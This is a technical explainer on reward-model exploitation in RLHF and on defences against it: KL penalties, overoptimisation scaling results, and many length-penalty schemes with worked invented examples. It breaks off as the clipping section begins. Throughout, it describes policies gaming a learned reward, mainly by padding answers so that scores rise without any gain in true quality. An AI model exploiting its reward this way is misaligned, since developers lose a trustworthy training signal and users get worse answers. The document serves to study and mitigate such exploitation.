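# Length penalties, reward clipping and reward-model refresh as defences against reward-model exploitation

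## What does it mean to exploit a reward model, and where can a defence act?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a limited set of human choices and use it to score everything else. They then train the language model to raise that score. Developers want to raise the true reward, meaning the quality of the answers as the people concerned would judge it, but the reward model only approximates this. Exploitation occurs when training raises the score without raising the true reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual symptoms as repetitive, overly verbose or stylistically exaggerated outputs.

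Many papers call reward-model exploitation "reward hacking", a term that also covers other failures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, separates exploitation of a learned reward from gaming of visible test cases, tampering with the environment in which code runs, and neglect of qualities that nobody measures. It warns against pooling them into one rate. They also need different remedies, since the fix for a coding model that rewrites its own tests won't be the same as for a chat model that pads its answers. For learned rewards, developers can intervene at three different points in the training loop by penalising length, capping the reward, or retraining the reward model on the language model's current answers.

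### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It usually starts as a copy of a model already fine-tuned on good example answers. Researchers measure how far the policy has drifted by comparing it with a frozen copy of that starting model, called the reference policy.

To build the reward model, developers draw two responses to the same prompt from the starting model and ask a rater which is better. They then fit a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, using the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in score into a probability of winning:

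$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance that the rater picks $y_1$, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected.

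This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the reward scale has no natural zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Anyone who caps the reward must therefore choose a reference point. The loss also covers only the sort of response that the starting model gives, so it does not determine the score of a response three times as long as any in the data.

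Next, the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and a training update makes the responses that scored better than expected more likely. The value function is the average reward the current policy can expect on a prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus that value. Most experiments on exploitation use one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

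Reward clipping replaces any reward beyond a set limit with the limit itself. It differs from the clipping in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which applies to the ratio between a response's new and old probability. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further no longer improves the training objective. This slows changes to the policy but leaves the reward unchanged.

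Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops PPO's value network, which saves a good deal of memory, but keeps its ratio clipping. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With this division, multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor has no effect. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a bonus in their own training code, which doubled the reward for all correct verdicts in some groups, cancelled out almost exactly.

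A reward model can also steer a language model's output without training it. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Exploitation occurs here too, because picking the top of a large sample also picks out the reward model's largest errors. Researchers often compare the results of these methods by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's response to another's.

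### The KL penalty and the policy it leads to

Without a restraint, policy training would favour whichever responses scored highest. The standard restraint is a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own responses, measured in nats. For example, if the policy gives only responses that together make up one in a thousand of the reference policy's, and keeps their relative proportions, the divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats.

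With the charge, the training objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. In PPO, developers usually apply it response by response, subtracting $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having it: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

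This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all responses, $Z(x)$, makes the probabilities sum to one. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. Real training with PPO or GRPO only approximates this policy, but the formula shows which responses training favours.

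It also shows how an error in the reward model affects the optimal policy. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one by 0.3, then with $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy produces the overrated response 1.35 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $e^{3}$, about 20. Raising $\beta$ lowers the ratio, but it shrinks the effect of real quality differences in the same proportion.

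Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. This gave them direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO is still open to exploitation, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that it degrades at high KL divergence much as RLHF does.

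### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring exploitation requires a measure of the true reward, and collecting enough human labels to provide one is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked how the gold score changed.

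The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score from the small reward model went on rising. That later stage is overoptimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty's.) The score starts at zero, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

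As an invented example, let $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$. Setting the slope $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$ to zero gives $\log d = 2$, so the gain peaks at about 2.2 when $d = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The gain falls back to zero at $\log d = \alpha/\beta = 3$, or about 403 nats. Over a 300-token response, 55 nats averages less than 0.2 nats per token.

This curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a developer need not stop exactly there. Stopping at 25 or 100 nats loses only about 6% of the best gain. But the position of the peak depends heavily on the constants. If $\beta$ falls from 0.3 to 0.25, the peak moves from 55 nats to about 181. Outside a simulation, developers have no gold reward model, so they don't know the constants and cannot find the peak from the reward model's own score.

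Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to two ways in which a measure fails once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). In the milder one, the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, so selecting on the score selects partly for noise. If the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of true reward. Such noise makes the gains smaller than the score suggests but can never make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the old link between score and quality no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at some length beyond it. Exploitation therefore starts before overoptimisation, because part of the rise in score brings no true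 reward even while the true reward is still climbing.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ under reinforcement learning, with $\alpha$ nearly constant, so their curves peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the curve, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

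KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Best-of-n sampling followed a different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, and peaked at a far lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning. Its KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so even 60,000 samples per prompt give only about 10 nats. Two defences that end a run at the same KL divergence may therefore have allowed different amounts of optimisation.

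The models in that study are old and small, and it uses a gold reward model in place of human raters, so it can't measure the gap between what raters mark as better and what they actually want. Most later experiments have both weaknesses. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) trained a policy of 410 million parameters against reward models of 70 and 160 million, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as judge.

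Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger simulation, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, to study how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of $M$, and no faster. Gains from extra data are small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The result comes from best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of the optimum formula, with comparisons fixed in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when developers choose new comparisons as the policy changes.

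Raychev and colleagues studied reward models that write their verdicts in words, using a creative-writing task and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But they were usually worse for training. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. In the main comparison, where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge rose to a gold Elo rating of 803 (computed from pairwise wins, as in chess), then fell to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Even so, a high score on a static test is weak evidence that a reward model will hold up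 when a policy is optimised against it.

### Where a defence can act

The KL penalty alone does not prevent exploitation, because it penalises distance from the reference policy regardless of direction. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward-model scores with no more true reward than the reference policy. A defence therefore has to change the reward itself. In the optimum formula, every response's probability includes the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$, and a defence can change $r$ in three places.

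A defence can act on a feature of the response. If developers know that the reward model overrates long answers, they can subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ per token from the reward. This multiplies the probability of a response of $\ell$ tokens by a further $\exp(-\lambda\ell/\beta)$ before normalisation. The penalty takes little compute and needs no new labels, but it addresses only a bias that somebody has already identified. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) also warns that each extra term in a reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

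A defence can also act on the scale of the score. Clipping at a limit $c$ means that no response's factor can exceed $\exp(c/\beta)$, so a score far above $c$ counts no more than a score of $c$. A smooth function that levels off, such as a sigmoid, has a similar effect without the sharp corner. Developers don't need to know which feature the policy is exploiting. However, clipping removes real differences in quality above the limit along with false ones, and it leaves errors below the limit unchanged.

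The last place a defence can act is the reward model itself. Developers can refresh it, retraining or updating it to fit the responses the policy now gives, which reduces its error on those responses. This most directly addresses the cause of the downturn in the curves, the drift away from the reward model's training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited preference data from the starting policy does not in general correct for that drift. Wang and colleagues sort the wider literature similarly, into work that makes the reward less crude, work that restrains the optimisation, and work that updates the evaluator alongside the policy. Refreshing is usually the most expensive defence because, in its plain form, it needs new preference labels every time.

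## How do length penalties work, and when do they punish good answers?

A length penalty lowers a response's reward as the response gets longer, usually by a fixed amount per token. It works well only if that amount roughly matches how much the reward model overrates length. If the penalty is too small, the policy still gains by padding its answers. If it is too large, a thin short answer can score higher than a thorough long one. The right amount also differs between prompts, which makes the penalty hard to set.

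### Why length is the usual exploit

Raters tend to choose longer answers, which are often better because they have room for more detail and evidence. But raters also sometimes choose the longer answer when the extra text adds nothing. The preference data record only which answer raters chose, so a reward model fitted to them can't easily separate the value of the content from the effect of the length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, treat this as a causal problem. Content and length influence each other in natural text, so comparing natural responses cannot isolate the effect of length on the score. A policy can also change length more easily than it can correct a factual error, because adding a paragraph takes no extra knowledge, whatever the subject.

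The best-known early evidence comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama models of 7 billion parameters with PPO on three preference datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, with upvotes standing in for preferences.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies that a language model wrote, one under a prompt for good output and one under a prompt for bad output.

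The preferred answer was longer in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. To explain this, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero throughout training. Where it was large, the reward model had nearly always scored the longer answer higher, including in most of its confident mistakes. The reward models had apparently learned little from most of the data and a great deal from a small set of easy pairs in which length predicted the preferred answer.

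PPO raised reward partly by making responses longer. Singhal and colleagues grouped responses into 20-token length bands and measured how much of the reward gain remained when they compared responses of similar length. Only 2% remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack answers started close to the length limit, so they had little room to grow.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content altogether:

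$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the response and $L$ is a target length, for example 156 tokens on WebGPT. The policy trained on this formula beat the starting policy in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may share the bias towards length. But that bias can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight samples from the starting policy gave longer answers on WebGPT than the length formula did (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of comparisons. The length formula also did worse on WebGPT and RLCD without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to lengthen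 its answers with more descriptive writing.

They then tested seven ways to limit response length. The table gives each one's win rate against standard PPO, with mean length in tokens in brackets.

| Intervention | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no PPO | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Standard PPO | 50% (230) | 50% (257) | 50% (94) |
| Length penalty | no result | no result | 44% (72) |
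| KL penalty three times as strong | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Rescaling rewards by their running mean and spread | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Leaving long outputs out of the updates | 48% (127) | no result | no result |
| Balancing the preference data by length | no result | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Adding pairs with an answer to another prompt as the loser | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |
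| Training the reward model on low-confidence pairs | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |

No intervention worked in every setting. The length penalty added $(1-\ell/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $N$ is a maximum length and $\sigma$ is the running standard deviation of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward never rose during training with this penalty. This is roughly what one would expect if the reward models had learned little besides length, since the penalty would then leave little to optimise. On Stack, balancing the data produced a policy that beat standard PPO with answers shorter than the starting policy's. On WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation with length hardly changed.

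These models and reward models are old, and current reward models are much better, but the bias remains. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, against a recent open reward model, and Qwen's answers doubled in length.

### Growth that comes from the training loss

Answers can also get longer when the reward has no length bias at all. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and the usual implementation averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses:

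$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{seq}} = \frac{\bar\phi_1 + \dots + \bar\phi_G}{G}, \qquad \bar\phi_i = \frac{\phi_{i,1} + \dots + \phi_{i,T_i}}{T_i}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $T_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\phi_{i,t}$ is the contribution of one token, roughly the advantage times the ratio of its new to its old probability. Each token therefore gets a push proportional to the advantage divided by the length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.005 per token if it has 200 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Because training discourages each token less in a long wrong answer, wrong answers tend to grow. Among right answers, short ones get a stronger push per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes much of the growth in response length that people had taken for "learning to reason" to longer incorrect responses.

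*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over all tokens in the group at once, instead of within each response first, also introduces a bias. The right answers collectively count in proportion to their average length, as do the wrong ones, so if the wrong answers are longer, suppressing them dominates the update. Huang and colleagues instead average over tokens separately among the above-average and the below-average responses, then weight the two results by the number of responses in each. On maths problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a final accuracy of 47.0%, against 44.8% with the per-response average and 43.6% with the all-token average. With a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems, the final accuracy was no better than with the per-response average.

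According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this effect is modest in GRPO, where the updates from good and bad responses roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for each whole response.

Changing how the loss averages over tokens removes the cause of this kind of growth, whereas a length penalty can only hide it by distorting a reward that did not cause it. Developers should therefore find out which answers are growing before they add a penalty. Growth mainly among low-scoring answers suggests that the loss is the cause, while growth among answers whose scores rise with each added paragraph suggests exploitation. In reasoning models, the growth may also be in the reasoning trace, the working that the model writes before its answer. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes responses that lengthened rapidly during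 RLHF, mostly in this trace. The reward model scored only the final answer, so NVIDIA does not count this as reward hacking.

### The linear penalty, with a worked example

Written out, a fixed charge of $\lambda$ per token gives

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\ell$$

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses this form as a baseline with $\lambda = 0.001$, so a 500-token answer loses 0.5 points of reward.

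Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus 0.005 per token, and the policy can give any of three answers to a prompt. All the numbers here are invented.

| Answer | True quality | Tokens | Score, no penalty | Score, λ = 0.005 | Score, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 200 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 320 | 3.1 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| C | 2.6 | 400 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |

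With no penalty, B beats A although it is a worse answer, because its 120 extra tokens add 0.6 points to its reward. A penalty of 0.005 per token cancels this bias exactly and restores the correct ranking. Doubling the penalty makes A beat C, the best of the three answers, because the reward is now biased against length by 0.005 per token, as much as it originally favoured it.

Any $\lambda$ between about 0.0008 and 0.008 would rank these three answers correctly, but training responds to the size of the gaps as well as their order. At $\lambda = 0.001$, A leads B by 0.02 points, while the true gap is 0.5. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and the KL penalty's $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A only 1.2 times as often as B. With the bias fully removed, it would give A about 150 times as often. A weak penalty can therefore rank answers correctly while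 the policy still writes many padded ones.

### Why no single coefficient fits all prompts

The example works because the length bias is the same for every token and every prompt. Suppose a second prompt has three answers with the same qualities and lengths, but the reward model adds nothing for length. The penalty of 0.005 that was exactly right for the first prompt now gives scores of 1.0, −0.1 and 0.6, as in the last column of the table, so A again beats C, the best answer.

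In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how scores changed with response length in reward models trained on a public set of assistant dialogues. Below 100 tokens, the score rose almost linearly with length. Between 100 and 200 tokens it rose more slowly, and above 200 the researchers could not distinguish the relation from noise.

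A linear penalty fitted to short answers will therefore over-penalise long ones. In an invented example, the reward model adds 0.005 per token for the first 100 tokens, half that for the next 100, and nothing after that. Answers A and C then both gain 0.75. A linear penalty of 0.005 per token takes 1.0 from A and 2.0 from C, leaving A with 1.75 and C with 1.35, so C scores lower despite being the better answer. The break at 200 tokens is specific to that dataset and shouldn't be applied to others. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, answers grew from about 1,200 tokens to over 2,300, so their reward model evidently still rewarded length far beyond 200 tokens.

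Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, learns how reward varies with length instead of assuming the relationship is linear. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. Next, they train a small neural network to predict that model's reward from length alone. They then continue training the reward model with an added term that penalises correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, updating the two models in turn.

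The correction lowered the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 80% to 71% on held-out pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, and raised it from 59% to 67% where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0% because people chose the longer answer more often. The corrected model was still better for choosing answers. In best-of-8 sampling, it raised the win rate over the starting policy from 70.3% to 72.8%, after a statistical adjustment for the judge's own length bias, and cut the mean length from 170 tokens to 146. These gains are modest, and with DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model the adjusted win rate hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues tested only best-of-8 and DPO, so their results do not show how the corrected reward holds up under PPO.

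A curve in length still treats all prompts alike, and people don't want the same length for every question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, where raters tend to prefer fuller answers, with a question about what makes garlic taste hot. Their reward model has one output for quality and one for length, plus a weight that depends on the prompt:

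$$r(x,y) = r_q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_\ell(x,y)$$

Extra loss terms push the correlation between $r_q$ and length towards zero and raise the correlation between $r_\ell$ and length. The weight $w(x)$ sets how much length should count for prompt $x$.

Bu and colleagues used WebGPT to compare the prompt-dependent reward model with two methods that suppress length on every prompt. One balances the training data by length, and the other, ODIN, is a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length. The ordinary reward model got 64% of the "length-neutral" pairs wrong but only 19% of the "length-sensitive" ones. Balancing the data changed these error rates to 37% and 44%, and ODIN's were similar. The prompt-dependent model's were 47% and 30%. Its overall accuracy was 63.2%, one point above the ordinary model's, while the other two methods were three to four points below the ordinary model. After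 PPO, with GPT-4o as judge, the prompt-dependent model's policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary model's policy and lost 28%. The policy trained with the length-balanced reward model won 25% and lost 45%, and it did worst on length-sensitive prompts.

These results support the idea that uniform corrections punish good long answers, but the test is somewhat circular. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so "length-sensitive" partly means that the longer answer won. We also cannot tell from the data whether raters wanted the extra material or were merely swayed by it.

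Kim and colleagues try to separate these two cases by rewriting answers. When the reward model scores the longer answer in a pair higher, they shorten it to the length of the other answer while keeping its meaning. If the ranking reverses in more than half of these comparisons, they treat the original preference as length bias and retrain the reward model with the opposite label. They also train it on pairs of equal length in which one answer has worse content. This method needs no coefficient, but it relies on an automatic check that the rewriting kept the meaning. If the shorter version lost a useful detail, the reward model learns from the new label to ignore that detail.

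Corrections that take less work rely on stronger assumptions. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes adding a linear length term to the reward model's training loss, so that the rest of the model fits what length doesn't explain. Another approach estimates the length bias from a finished reward model's scores and subtracts it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that this assumes the true reward does not depend on length. When longer answers really are better, the subtraction also removes reward they deserve.

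### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li and colleagues argue that subtracting a length penalty from the reward is itself part of the problem. An additive penalty rewards brevity whatever the quality of the answer, so the policy can always gain reward by making its answers very short. GRPO makes this worse. When all the answers in a group have nearly the same quality, the length term supplies most of the differences between their rewards, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales those small differences up to the same spread as large ones. In their tests, additive penalties lowered the task reward at every strength.

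Their alternative is Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length. For chat training it works as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of eight responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores each one.
2. The training code subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and passes the difference through a sigmoid. This gives a reward $R$ between 0 and 1.
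3. It compares each response's length $\ell$ with the group's mean length $\bar\ell$ and computes the factor
$$S = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$
4. It multiplies $R$ by $S$, and GRPO computes the advantages from the products as usual.

A bad answer with $R$ near 0 gains almost nothing by being short, but among good answers, shorter ones score higher. Using the group's mean length also keeps the penalty from growing just because a prompt needs long answers.

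To choose $\alpha$, Li and colleagues imagine a response with the group's highest reward and the group's average length, and require that its rescaled reward be no lower than the group's average. They measure how often this condition holds in a short trial run and take the largest $\alpha$ for which it holds almost always (for example, 99.9% of the time). They don't try to protect every top-scoring answer. If 15 of 16 answers are equally good, the group's average is close to their rewards, and a long answer among them may fall below it. They leave out groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward, because those groups can't meet the condition unless all the answers are the same length.

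The procedure gave $\alpha = 0.33$ for maths and code, but only 0.00133 for chat. At the chat value, an answer twice the average length loses 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length. Such a small penalty probably works because many good answers get almost equal rewards near the top of the sigmoid, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between them. If so, the penalty mostly decides between answers whose rewards are otherwise almost equal.

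GR³ raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, where a language model judges answers to difficult chat prompts, from 77.2 to 92.8, while plain GRPO raised it to 90.6. The mean answer length rose from 1,171 tokens to 1,178 with GR³ and to 2,343 with GRPO. Li and colleagues did not adjust these scores for length, so any bias in the judge towards long answers should have favoured GRPO. On AlpacaEval, which also has no human judges but does adjust for length, the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 40.1 to 33.9 with GRPO and rose to 44.1 with GR³.

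Unlike subtracting a length penalty, multiplying by one gives results that depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Applied directly to the unpenalised scores in the worked example, with $\alpha = 0.33$, GR³'s factor gives 2.47 for A, 2.31 for B and 3.22 for C, which is the correct order. Adding 10 points to every score changes none of the reward model's predicted preferences, but the results become 10.70, 9.74 and 10.21, so A beats C. Negative scores are worse, because shrinking a negative number raises it, so the longest bad answer does best. The sigmoid in step 2 prevents negative rewards and ties the scale to a reference answer.

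The same caution applies to *GIFT* (2025), which divides the learned reward by $\sqrt{\ell}$. Even with that correction, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GIFT averaged 4,291 tokens, against 2,203 with GRPO, although the GIFT model did better on length-adjusted comparisons.

### Correcting a bias or saving tokens

Many recent length penalties are meant to save tokens rather than prevent exploitation. In training on maths or code, a program checks the answer, and a longer solution earns nothing extra for its length. Developers penalise length there because tokens cost money and take time to generate. The right coefficient then depends on how much accuracy a developer would give up for a shorter answer, which can't be determined from the reward. When the penalty is meant to correct a biased reward model, the coefficient should instead match the size of the bias.

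Threshold penalties are common in this kind of training. The version in DAPO, an open-source training system, charges nothing up to a length of $\ell_T - \ell_C$, then a charge that grows in a straight line and reaches its maximum at $\ell_T$:

$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le \ell_T-\ell_C\\[2pt] \dfrac{\ell_T-\ell_C-\ell}{\ell_C} & \ell_T-\ell_C<\ell\le\ell_T\\[6pt] -1 & \ell>\ell_T\end{cases}$$

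If $\ell_T$ is 4,000 tokens and $\ell_C$ is 1,000, a 3,500-token answer receives half the maximum penalty. This stops runaway outputs but does little about ordinary length bias, because an answer padded from 200 tokens to 800 receives no penalty. A fixed limit can also cut off answers to hard problems. When Li and colleagues tested a hard cut-off at 4,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, was 32.5%, compared with 41.0% under plain GRPO.

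Other penalties apply only to correct answers, so that a model can't profit from being brief and wrong. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out one such reward, which Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\}\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The aim is to avoid penalising answers too heavily on hard problems that need long solutions, but Li and colleagues found that a close variant penalises answers to easy problems too heavily. On an easy prompt, the correct answers are nearly the same length. If their standard deviation is 5 tokens, an answer 5 tokens longer than average gets the same penalty as one 1,000 tokens longer than average on a prompt where the standard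 deviation is 1,000. The model learns to skip steps. Accuracy on MATH500, an easier set of problems, was 60.5% with the stronger of two settings, compared with 87.2% under GRPO, while accuracy on AIME 2024 hardly changed.

A length penalty that applies only to correct answers also has no direct equivalent in chat, where no answer is simply correct. Li and colleagues tried penalising length only when an answer's reward was above a chosen threshold. At every threshold they tried, the policy ended with a lower reward than under GRPO and gave shorter answers than the starting model.

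NVIDIA used a group-relative scheme for the reasoning traces in *Nemotron 3 Nano*. It gives shorter responses in a group a bonus and longer ones a matching penalty, with an extra bonus for the shortest responses among those with top scores. NVIDIA reports 30% less verbosity with no loss of accuracy. Its later report *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes repeatedly tightening and loosening such penalties during training.

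An independent comparison was less favourable to both NVIDIA's scheme and GR³. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two models on open-ended prompts and measured how much of the improvement from unpenalised training survived when responses were about 30% shorter. GR³ kept 70% to 76% of it and NVIDIA's scheme kept 68% to 75%. For this comparison, they ran GR³ on the smaller model with $\alpha = 0.3$. That is far above the chat value that Li and colleagues calibrated, but the two values aren't directly comparable because Weng, Bi and colleagues trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. GR³ lost some of the improvement at every strength they tried.

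Part of the loss came from the penalty pushing good answers below their group's average score. This can happen when a response is only slightly better than average, and training then makes that response less likely. With a learned reward model, GR³ reversed the sign of the advantage for 5% of responses. When Weng and colleagues reduced the same scores to pass or fail, the figure was 0.1%, which helps to explain why methods that work in maths can do harm in chat. On the smaller model, setting the reversed advantages to zero raised the surviving share of the improvement from 76% to 87%.

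The paper's own method, QGLAS, rules out reversals. It computes advantages from the quality scores alone, then gives a bonus only to above-average responses that are shorter than the average length of that group. The bonus is larger when the group's scores are similar. At about 32% compression, QGLAS kept 98% to 102% of the improvement on benchmarks mostly judged by GPT-4.1.

This protects good answers only to the extent that the reward model scores them highly. In the worked example, the unpenalised scores are 3.0, 3.1 and 4.6, with an average of 3.57. Only C scores above that, so there is no shorter above-average answer to receive a bonus. QGLAS therefore leaves all three advantages unchanged and B still wrongly beats A, an error the plain linear penalty corrects at the right coefficient. A developer who trusts the reward model and wants shorter answers has good reason to choose a method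 like QGLAS, but if the reward model overrates length, its ranking has to change.

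## How does clipping or bounding the reward limit exploitation?

A limit on the reward caps what the policy can gain from any exploit, including one that nobody has identified, which a length penalty does not do. The protection depends on how large the limit is relative to the KL penalty, and some training algorithms undo much of it.

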